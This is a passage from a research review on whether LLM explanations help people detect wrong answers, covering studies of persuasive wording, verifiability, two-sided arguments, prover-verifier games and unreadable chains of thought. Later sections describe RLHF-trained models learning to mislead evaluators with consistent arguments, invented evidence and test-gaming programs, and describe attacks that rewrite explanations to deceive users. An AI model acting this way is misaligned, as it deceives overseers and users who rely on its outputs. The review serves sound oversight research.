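| Missing step | 39.4 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Missing steps were the hardest to notice. Contradictions and invented details are there in the text, but readers have to work out for themselves that a step is missing. Some participants may also have thought the step was too obvious to state. Park and colleagues examined chains that six models produced without planted errors, and missing steps were the most common flaw, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of chains.

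People who missed a planted error reacted almost as though the chain had been sound. Their agreement averaged 4.08 and their trust 3.12, compared with 3.30 and 1.99 for people who noticed the error. Noticing an error may have lowered agreement, or people who already agreed with the verdict may have read less critically. The experiment could not tell these possibilities apart, because researchers cannot assign participants to notice an error.

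The researchers could assign the tone, however, and reworded the chains to sound hedged ("might", "seems"), neutral, or confident ("definitely", "without doubt"). Participants reported errors in 50.4% of hedged chains, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones, but their agreement and stated trust hardly changed.

These percentages seem to include the chains without errors, since the average for flawed chains alone is about 58%. Part of the drop could come from fewer false alarms, although tone had its largest effect when steps were missing. Moral questions also have no agreed right answer, so the experiment measured how closely people examined the reasoning but not how well they decided.

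### Persuasive wording

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied how persuasively explanations were written. Their 320 participants read a table of facts about a person and predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time. One group saw only the prediction, while the others also read a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation of similar length. All the explanations supported the model's actual prediction, so the study did not cover explanations meant to deceive.

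Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that more persuasive explanations would increase reliance and lower accuracy. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Reliance rose with explanations, but only neutral explanations differed significantly from the prediction alone. The rise was smaller with extreme persuasion, perhaps because the exaggerated language put people off. The presence of an explanation therefore seems to have mattered more than its persuasive style.

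To find out why higher reliance did not improve accuracy, Marusich and colleagues analyzed right and wrong predictions separately. Without explanations, people followed right predictions more often than wrong ones. Their reliance on wrong predictions rose when explanations were added, by at least as much as their reliance on right ones. Their discernment therefore seems to have weakened, as in the invented example at the start of this section.

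A smaller share of participants also outperformed the model when explanations were worded persuasively. The share was 22.5% with persuasive explanations and 23.8% with extremely persuasive ones, compared with 31.2% with neutral explanations and 30.0% with the prediction alone. These differences were not statistically significant, and neither analysis was planned in advance, so weaker discernment is a hypothesis to test in a new experiment.

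### Why explanations raise acceptance

One proposed cause is that people take fluent writing as a sign of competence. Ryser and colleagues cite earlier work in which users found fluent, well-structured answers more trustworthy whether or not they were correct. The nearly identical ratings in Kim and colleagues' study fit this idea, because ChatGPT defended wrong answers as smoothly as right ones. But none of these experiments varied fluency while keeping the content the same. Steyvers and colleagues varied length, but longer explanations usually give more reasons too, and either the length or the reasons could make a reader more confident.

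There is better evidence that confident wording affects users, because two experiments manipulated it, though they found different effects. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, the model stated how sure it was of the answer itself, on subjects that most participants knew little about. Confident wording made them believe that the answer was more likely to be right. In Park and colleagues' study, the confident phrases were spread through the reasoning, and participants could consult their own moral views. The phrases made them report fewer errors in the reasoning but didn't change their opinion of the verdict. Either difference between the studies might explain the different results.

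Models may sound more confident than they are because of the order in which they write. Steyvers and colleagues had each model choose its answer before explaining it, an order called predict-then-explain. They suggest that a model that has already chosen an answer writes the explanation that best fits it, which tends to be assertive. They also suggest that training on human preferences may contribute, because people prefer long, detailed explanations. Their experiments did not test either idea.

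Checking an explanation also takes effort. In Kim and colleagues' study, participants spent an average of 2.11 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.08 minutes when they did not. In Bansal and colleagues' study, few of the participants who described how they had used the explanations said they had checked the system's reasoning with them, and more said the highlights had helped them read faster. Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute their participants' continued reliance to the burden of the editing task.

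A user who expects an answer to be right may reasonably decide that checking it is not worth the time. But none of these experiments shows how much that decision contributes to overreliance. Kim and colleagues varied whether sources were available, but not how much work it took to use them. A direct test would keep the error the same, vary how hard the answer is to check, and measure how often people accept it.

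## Explanations that help users find errors

If people accept wrong answers partly because checking takes effort, explanations should help when they make checking easier. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Its standard is complementary performance, in which a person helped by an AI system does better than either would alone.

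### Finding an answer and checking one

Their main example is a maze. An AI system draws a path that it claims leads from the entrance to the exit. Finding a path may require searching the whole maze, but the user can check the drawn one just by following it and looking for walls. Suppose instead that a chatbot tells a user that a rash is harmless "because rashes of this kind clear up on their own". The user would need medical knowledge or another source to check that reason, just as they would to check the claim without it.

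The same kind of explanation can help users check the answer to one question but not another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to verify where Albert Einstein was born. Highlighted praise in a film review isn't enough to verify that the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. Similarly, a single path drawn through a maze isn't enough to verify which of three exits is closest, because the user needs the shortest path to each.

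Finding a flaw in an explanation is also less useful than confirming a sound one. If the path a system draws through a maze crosses a wall, the maze may still have a valid path, so the system's answer may still be right. The user has to solve the maze to find out, so the explanation has saved no time.

On this view, an explanation for a single decision doesn't have to be faithful. If the drawn path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the maze can be solved, regardless of how the system arrived at its answer.

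Fok and Weld listed 29 tasks from earlier studies of AI advice. They judged that the explanations let people verify the answer in five of these tasks. Explanations clearly produced complementary performance only in those five. This fits their thesis but is not an independent test of it, because they classified the explanations after the results were known.

### Making mazes harder and routes easier to follow

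Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested a similar idea in five experiments with 731 people. They treat overreliance as a choice. A user can accept the answer, solve the problem alone or check the explanation, and chooses by weighing effort against benefit. In a simplified form, if an answer has a probability *e* of being wrong and catching an error is worth *B*, checking pays when

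e · B > c,

where *c* is the cost of the effort. If one answer in five is wrong and catching an error is worth a dollar, a user should check only if the effort seems to cost less than 20 cents.

Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the suggested route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

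In the first experiment, highlighting the route reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no clear difference in the 25-by-25 or 10-by-10 mazes. The researchers had expected no benefit in the 10-by-10 mazes, which people can solve quickly without help, but they had predicted one in the 25-by-25 mazes.

Two further experiments varied how hard it was to check the route. One version replaced the highlighting with a written list of turns, which participants had to trace on the maze themselves. Other versions made it more obvious where the route crossed a wall. Overreliance fell more when the explanation took less effort to use. It also fell when the researchers paid more for correct answers. In the last experiment, participants put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to follow and on explanations for harder mazes.

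These results are good evidence that overreliance depends partly on how much effort checking takes. But every wrong route contained a visible error by design, so anyone who followed the route could find it. A language model's explanation of a wrong answer often contains no visible error.

### Visual puzzles and logic questions

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on two kinds of task and got very different results. They began with visual puzzles, in which people choose the panel that completes a pattern of shapes. Each of 27 students answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer and then an explanation, and could change their answer after each. The explanation was either text written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap of the image regions that most affected another model's answer.

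| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 37.0 | 49.8 | 48.8 |
| Confidence (1–5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made participants more accurate but not more confident. The explanation made them significantly more confident but not more accurate.

In a second experiment, 100 students, split into five groups of 20, each solved ten puzzles, and the AI system was right on six. Students without help got 24.6% right, while the four groups with help scored between 53.5% and 60.5% and did not differ significantly. When the AI was wrong, students who read a language model's explanations rejected its answer and chose the right one 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for students who saw the AI's probability for each option. Differences in this rate across the groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

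The students did not make the best use of the probabilities. A simple rule would have scored 69.5%, compared with the students' own 60.5%. The rule takes the AI's answer when its top probability leads the next by more than 10 percentage points, and otherwise keeps the student's answer.

The third experiment used LSAT questions, with 20 students in each of four groups. The AI system was again right on six questions out of ten.

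| Help | Right AI answers accepted (%) | AI errors corrected (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5 | 27.5 | 48.5 |
| With probabilities | 55.0 | 35.0 | 47.0 |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3 | 36.2 | 55.5 |
| With a language model's explanation | 89.2 | 47.5 | 72.5 |

Only the group given the language model's explanations was more accurate than the AI alone, which scored 60%. The study had no group working without the AI, so it does not fully establish complementary performance. Of the 24-point gain over seeing only the AI's answer, 16 points came from accepting more right answers and 8 from correcting more errors. Even this group left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

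The contrast between the tasks fits the idea that explanations help when readers can check them. A reader can compare an explanation of an LSAT question with the text of the question, but has to translate a description of a visual pattern back into shapes. Cohen and colleagues suggest this difference in format as one possible cause, but the experiments also used different models and prompts. The puzzle prompt called for an explanation of the best choice, while the LSAT prompt called for a sentence or two from GPT-5 on every option, along with its confidence in each. Comparing the options may have helped readers as much as reading the reasons for one of them.

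The result also needs to be replicated, because each group had only 20 students, all from technical fields, and the error-correction rates come from four questions. The paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy and for error correction, and one of the two is probably a mistake. A much larger study by Bansal and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations on LSAT questions.

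### Arguments for and against an answer

Asking a model to explain every possible label can make it more robust, and people may also benefit from arguments on more than one side. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with five groups of 25 people who had finished high school. The participants judged DeepSeek-R1's answers to problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. They knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers, half of them right, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

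One group saw only R1's answer. The others also saw R1's full chain of thought, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against the answer. A separate model wrote the arguments after R1 had answered.

| Explanation | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4 | 54.2 | 53.1 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 60.5 |
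| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 57.5 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 60.4 |

The paper also reports precision *P*, the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall *R*, the share of right answers that people accepted. Because half of the answers were right, these two figures determine the share of wrong answers accepted:

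R(1 − P) / P.

For reasoning traces, this gives 0.760 × 0.421 / 0.579, or about 55%. The same calculation gives 53% with no explanation, 58% with a one-sided argument and 47% with arguments on both sides. These figures differ slightly from those in the table, but two-sided arguments do best in both.

The results for reasoning traces are less negative than the paper's abstract, which describes traces as persuasive but not informative. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and changed acceptance of wrong ones by no more than 2 points in either set of figures. Discernment, the difference between the two acceptance rates, was 21.0 points with traces, 20.8 with arguments on both sides and 6.2 with no explanation. "False trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest with no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% with traces and 40.9% with two-sided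 arguments.

The significance tests compare every other condition with two-sided arguments, so none compares traces with no explanation. People were significantly more likely to accept a wrong answer with a one-sided argument than with two-sided arguments (p = 0.017). Their acceptance of wrong answers with traces (p = 0.139) or no explanation (p = 0.156) did not differ significantly from that with two-sided arguments. Overall accuracy was significantly lower with no explanation than with two-sided arguments (p = 0.032), but a simpler analysis in the same paper gives a range of −2.6 to 17.0 points for this 7.3-point difference. The evidence for two-sided arguments is promising but not strong.

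An argument against a right answer can also be empty. For one integral that R1 had solved correctly, the argument against the answer only listed mistakes that someone might make, such as getting −1 instead of 1 in one step, without identifying any in the solution. Such arguments may unsettle people who have good reason to be sure. Among participants who said they knew the answer immediately, accuracy was 80.0% with no explanation and 61.5% with two-sided arguments, although these subgroups were small.

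Participants accepted the most wrong answers when they saw the one-sided arguments, yet they rated these the most helpful. They found the one-sided arguments helpful in 83.0% of cases, compared with 72.4% for two-sided arguments and 56.5% for traces.

### Showing the evidence

A system can show the user the text that an answer should rest on instead of arguing for the answer. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal et al., 2023) compared the two approaches. Eighty people, 16 in each of five groups, each judged whether 20 claims were true or false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia and tried to make them hard to verify. One group saw only the claims. For each claim, the other groups also saw ten retrieved Wikipedia passages, GPT-3.5's explanation of why the claim was true or false, both the passages and the explanation, or GPT-3.5's arguments for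 and against the claim. The model had access to the same passages, and 78% of its one-sided explanations reached the right verdict.

Overall accuracy was 74% with explanations, 73% with passages and 59% with neither. Explanations were faster to use, at 1.01 minutes per claim compared with 2.53 for passages. But these are averages, and results differed greatly between claims that GPT-3.5 judged correctly in its one-sided explanation and claims that it got wrong.

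| Help | Accuracy when the explanation was right (%) | Accuracy when it was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61 | 49 |
| Passages | 79 | 54 |
| Explanation | 87 | 35 |
| Passages and explanation | 87 | 43 |
| Arguments for and against | 73 | 56 |

People did worse with a wrong explanation than with no help. The passages protected them from being misled, but raised accuracy on these claims only from 49% to 54%. Some of the claims were probably hard for people as well as for the model, and the passages lacked some of the necessary evidence for about a fifth of all claims.

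Adding the explanation to the passages removed much of this protection. People who saw both were right on 43% of the claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong, but the groups were so small that the difference from passages alone could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added explanations to links.

When the one-sided explanation was wrong, two-sided arguments helped readers about as much as passages did, but they gave readers no independent way to check the claim. One false claim placed Joe Torre third in all-time wins among baseball managers. GPT-3.5 repeated that rank in its argument for the claim and correctly placed him fifth in its argument against it. A reader could have checked his rank in the right passage, but not from the two arguments alone.

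People have to read evidence for it to help. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues put two documents for each claim inside the interface, one click away. Only 3 of their 208 participants never opened a document, whereas most of Kim and colleagues' participants opened none of the linked sources. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as was used to build it. A document gave the full original quotation, which was only about badly placed windmills, so readers could see that the claim left out an important condition.

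Participants saw an AI system's verdict on each of eight claims and chose whether to use it or do more research. Half of the verdicts were right. One group read explanations of the verdict, another read explanations of the system's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and the system's certainty as a percentage. On average, people used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones, with no significant difference between the groups.

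This experiment cannot show how much the evidence helped, because every participant had access to it. The rate of overreliance may also have been low because participants could ask for more research, which is easier than declaring the system wrong. The experiment does show that explanations can take the place of reading the documents. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations.

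Evidence can mislead too. Warren and colleagues removed the sources' names, and some participants tried to guess a document's reliability from its style. Some gave more credit to documents with statistics, even though they could not tell where the numbers came from.

### The price in time and right answers

Participants in Si and colleagues' study took two and a half times as long to read passages as to read explanations, and they took 2.7 minutes per claim when they had both. A more detailed display can also make checking harder. The researchers who used Martin-Boyle and colleagues' interface liked that it matched each claim to its evidence, but they found the display cluttered.

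Measures that make people more careful usually also cause them to reject more correct answers. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, people declined to use about a quarter of the correct verdicts. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe earlier studies that forced people to think before relying on the system, for example by making them wait for the explanation. This reduced overreliance, but also reliance on correct predictions.

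Whether two-sided arguments are worth this price depends on how often the model is right. In the study by Si and colleagues, they lowered accuracy by 14 points when the one-sided explanation was right and raised it by 21 when it was wrong. If the model is right with probability *a*, two-sided arguments therefore give better decisions overall only when

21(1 − a) > 14a,

which means when *a* is below 60%. The acceptance rates reported by Palod and colleagues put the threshold at about 64%. The same calculation for passages against one-sided explanations gives about 70%. These are rough estimates from small groups, and they assume that people would react in the same way to a more accurate model.

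Accepting a wrong answer may do more harm than rejecting a right one, so accuracy is not the only consideration. With a model that is right 90% of the time, two-sided arguments would be better only if accepting a wrong answer were at least five or six times as harmful. That could easily be true for a question about a medical dose but probably not for a trivia question.

To save time on easy questions, Si and colleagues suggest that a system could show its explanation when its answer is likely to be right, and the passages when its answer is likely to be wrong. This requires a confidence estimate that is low for wrong answers. If the model is confident in a mistake, the user would get a persuasive explanation and no evidence to check it against.

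## What each use demands of an explanation, and where the demands conflict

An explanation that works for one use can fail for another, because the uses differ in who or what receives the explanation and in what it has to achieve. The table lists adjusting a model's confidence and informing a person as separate uses.

| | Raising accuracy | Resisting planted text | Adjusting confidence | Informing a person |
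|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | The answering model | The predictor | A checking program | The user |
| When the model produces it | Before the answer | Before the answer | Before or after the answer | Before or after the answer |
| Property it needs | Steps that aid computation | A selection that leaves out hostile text and on which the prediction depends | Measurable quality that varies with correctness | Errors that the user can find with reasonable effort |
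| Measure of success | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Calibration error, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones | Accuracy of the user's decisions, and discernment |
| Typical failure | A mistaken step carries into the answer | The selection keeps the planted text or drops the evidence | A wrong answer comes with a factual, consistent explanation | Overreliance |

A model that reasons or filters always benefits from good explanations. But a checker, whether a program or a person, needs explanations that are visibly worse when the answer is wrong, because equally good explanations for right and wrong answers cannot help to tell them apart.

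### Three constructed cases

A reasoning chain that raises accuracy is not always easy to check, so developers who train for accuracy alone may not get checkable answers. Three hypothetical cases show why an explanation with one good property may lack the others.

In the first example, a shop sells 14 boxes of 6 postcards and takes back 9 cards. Asked how many cards stayed sold, a model writes "14:6 ja 84 hm ret9 zz 75" and correctly answers 75. The chain is useful because it stores the 84 needed for the subtraction. But a hurried reader could hardly check it, and a program that measured word overlap with the problem would give it a low score.

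The second case is a selection that is plausible but lets an attack through. The question is when the Harbor Museum closes on Fridays, and the passage gives 9 p.m. An attacker adds "The Harbor Library closes at 6 p.m. on Fridays." A rationalizer keeps both sentences, and the predictor answers 6 p.m. The selection looks sensible because both sentences give Friday closing times. A factuality check would not help, because a selection copied from the passage always passes it. Training on human rationales can make this failure more common, as it did for Chen and colleagues' bottleneck model.

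In the third case, a model outputs the claim that 2100 is a leap year because leap years are divisible by 4 and 2100 / 4 = 525. The division is correct and the answer follows from the stated rule, but the answer is wrong because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. If the model really did use the incomplete rule, the explanation is faithful as well as convincing, and there is no planted text for a filter to remove. A reader who remembers only the first half of the rule will probably accept the explanation.

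Models also defend wrong answers in practice. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) reports that models asked "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" sometimes answered yes to both. They gave a superficially coherent argument each time, although at least one answer had to be wrong.

### Chains that help models but not readers

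There are real examples of the unreadable chain too. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) fine-tuned four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to answer questions about events that overlap in time. They compared four kinds of training text: DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought, summaries of those chains, explanations written afterwards, and short chains that a program built to be correct. Training on R1's chains gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models, while the program's chains did worse than the summaries and explanations.

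The researchers then showed each of the four kinds of text to a different group of 25 people, who rated on a 5-point scale whether they could follow each step without confusion. R1's chains scored 3.46 and the program's chains scored 4.84. R1's chains were the most useful for training but the hardest to follow. The corrupted traces in the maze experiment had also helped models, even though they did not describe the problem.

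It is less certain how often models write unreadable chains. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 and two other models often mixed nonsense phrases and random words into their chains, then gave coherent final answers. But when *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the R1 test through a different hosting provider, the average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30. In the original test, 29.4% of chains scored above 7, while none scored above 5 in the repeat. Some of the nonsense may therefore come from how a provider runs the model.

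A chain can also be readable but leave out steps that a weaker checker needs. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) cut 84,396 chains by 12 larger models at many points, gave the beginnings to two small models, and measured how often the small models could finish the problem. More accurate models tended to write less helpful chains (correlation −0.39). The most accurate, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, ranked eleventh out of 12 for helpfulness.

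Accuracy and helpfulness do not always conflict. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 tied for third in accuracy and ranked first and third for helpfulness, but both wrote long, repetitive chains of reasoning that left readers with a lot of text to get through. Readable reasoning can also be a security risk, because it may expose a secret that the final answer withholds.

### The cost of making solutions checkable

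In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) directly measured the conflict between making solutions accurate and making them easy to check. They call a solution legible if a person or another trusted system can understand it well enough to spot any error. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school math problems and rewarded only correct answers. Accuracy rose, but the model began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible.

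OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that contractors given 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on more optimized solutions as on less optimized ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, which is where people most need to be able to check its work.

To keep solutions checkable, the researchers trained the strong model, called the prover, against a much weaker verifier. Ideally, the prover's solutions would all be right and the verifier would accept them all (completeness), while the verifier would reject every wrong solution, even from a prover trained to fool it (soundness). Training alternates between two phases:

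1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
2. The prover learns to convince the verifier. In a "helpful" role it should do so with right solutions, and in a "sneaky" role with wrong ones.

The wrong solutions from each round go into the verifier's next set of training data, so the same trick is less likely to work again.

For each problem and role, the prover writes a batch of solutions. Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score in its batch. The reward is

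- V′ if V′ > 0 and the solution fits the role,
- −V′ if V′ > 0 and the solution does not fit the role,
- −1 if V′ ≤ 0.

Suppose four helpful solutions score 2, 1, 0 and −1, and only the first is wrong. The average is 0.5, so the rewards are −1.5, 0.5, −1 and −1. The convincing wrong solution gets the largest penalty, but right solutions that fail to convince the verifier also get negative rewards.

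OpenAI's examples show how the sneaky solutions changed. Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. An early sneaky solution had 5 × 9 = 36. A later one multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3 and made the father 75. A reader can catch the first mistake from the arithmetic alone, but has to check the problem to catch the second.

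After several rounds, contractors judged the helpful solutions about as accurately as those of the original model. The method achieved only about half of the accuracy gain from rewarding correctness alone, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". Training worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. When the two were equal in size, the verifier did not become more robust.

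The experiment covered one set of fairly easy problems with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues say the tax may be too high because their model had to use the same text to solve the problem and to justify the answer. They suggest letting one model reason freely and having another turn the result into a clear solution.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried this with much smaller models. Their solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and accuracy was 56.9% after a separate translator had rewritten its solutions. A single model trained to be both correct and checkable scored 22.3%. They showed that the translator preserves accuracy, but did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

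When the translator is separate from the solver, it writes its explanation after the solver has chosen an answer, as in predict-then-explain. The explanation may therefore help a reader check the solution without showing whether a hint influenced the solver.

### Training on human approval

Developers could instead reward explanations that people approve of. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually trains a model to maximize a score that approximates human judgments. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs.

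The question-answering model's reward was based either on human judgments of similar arguments or on general preferences between chatbot responses. The reward for programs required them to pass only the two simplest tests, to imitate people's own checks. Evaluators had 3 minutes for each answer or 10 minutes for each program. The last two columns compare results before and after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted (%) | Mistaken judgments overall (%) |
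|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0 → 65.1 | 42.9 → 58.5 |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7 → 70.2 | 40.8 → 48.2 |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6 → 47.9 | 31.3 → 45.7 |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. Less careful checking does not explain the result, because evaluators used the full three minutes for questions both before and after RLHF and spent slightly longer on the programs after it.

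Approval becomes less informative as evaluators accept more wrong answers. Suppose half of the answers are right and evaluators accept 70% of those. If they also accept 41.0% of the wrong answers, about 63% of the accepted answers are right. If they accept 65.1% of the wrong ones, only about 52% are right, and approval is almost uninformative.

The training also removed some signs that a checker could have used. Before RLHF, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which evaluators noticed. After RLHF, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Ye and Durrett found that inconsistent explanations usually came with wrong answers. If training removes the inconsistency but not the error, a calibrator that relies on consistency can no longer use it to detect the error.

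The wrong programs became harder to read and better at passing evaluators' tests. One passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but often failed the evaluators' first test.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on true correctness. These models gave more right answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often than those of models trained on the imperfect rewards. This is compatible with Kirchner and colleagues' finding that rewarding correctness made solutions harder to judge, because they counted every mistaken judgment, whereas this comparison counts only wrong outputs that people accepted. A reward for correctness encourages neither clarity nor persuasion. Unreadable solutions can lead people to reject right answers as well as accept wrong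 ones, while persuasive solutions mainly lead people to accept answers.

### When the user becomes the target

Nobody in Wen and colleagues' experiment intended to mislead the evaluators, but an attacker might. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) studied attacks that alter only the explanation and leave the question and the model's wrong answer unchanged.

Each of their 205 participants saw 40 multiple-choice questions with an AI system's answers and explanations. Ten answers were right and had honest explanations, while 30 were wrong and had explanations framed to mislead. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7. The trust gap is

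ΔT = average trust with misleading explanations − average trust with honest explanations.

If people could tell right answers from wrong ones, the gap would be clearly negative. A gap of zero means that they trusted both equally, and a positive gap means that they trusted the wrong answers more.

When participants said they had based their rating on the explanation (about 65% of the time), trust averaged 4.53 for misleading explanations and 4.59 for honest ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Across all ratings, trust was about 0.37 lower for misleading explanations, so participants noticed some of the deception but still mostly trusted them. Participants who relied on their own knowledge rated their trust at 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

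The near-equality in the first group may partly reflect how people ended up in it. Participants chose the reason for each rating themselves, so someone who recognized a wrong answer could attribute the rating to their own knowledge. Such cases would not be counted in the group that relied on the explanation.

The gap also varied greatly by subject.

| Subject | Honest | Misleading | Trust gap |
|---|---|---|---|
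| Business and management | 4.56 | 5.07 | +0.51 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 4.76 | 5.10 | +0.34 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.76 | 4.68 | −0.08 |
| Mathematics and logic | 4.98 | 3.95 | −1.03 |
| Social sciences and law | 5.04 | 3.92 | −1.12 |
| Politics and history | 5.00 | 3.71 | −1.29 |

In Fan and colleagues' study, trust on easy questions was 3.69 with misleading explanations and 4.98 with honest ones. On hard questions, participants trusted the misleading explanations slightly more, by 0.20 points. This fits the evidence that people accept more errors when checking is difficult. The study measured stated trust rather than decisions, and three-quarters of the answers were wrong, so the figures may not hold in ordinary use.

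These attacks connect robustness with trust. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) points out that the usual definition of an adversarial input ignores people who see the model's output and may correct it. An attacker who can also change the explanation may be able to convince those people that a wrong answer is right. In one of the paper's scenarios, a doctor has made a wrong diagnosis that the model would have corrected, and the attacker makes the model agree with the doctor. This works only if the doctor keeps the wrong diagnosis, so a test of the model alone could not measure whether the attack succeeded.

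Rationalizers and filters act before the model answers, so they cannot stop someone from rewriting the explanation afterwards. The same attacker could also distort a confidence score computed from the explanation. Making the model more robust does not protect the user either, and it can make some explanations less useful. Krishna (2025), in *From Understanding to Improving Artificial Intelligence*, found that training against attacks can make it harder to give people practical advice on getting a better decision from a model.

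Fan and colleagues propose that a separate system verify the figures and citations in an explanation and label those it cannot confirm, but they did not test this. Such a system would have to check the final text the user reads. Even then, it could confirm that 2100 is divisible by 4 but fail to detect that the rule for leap years was incomplete.
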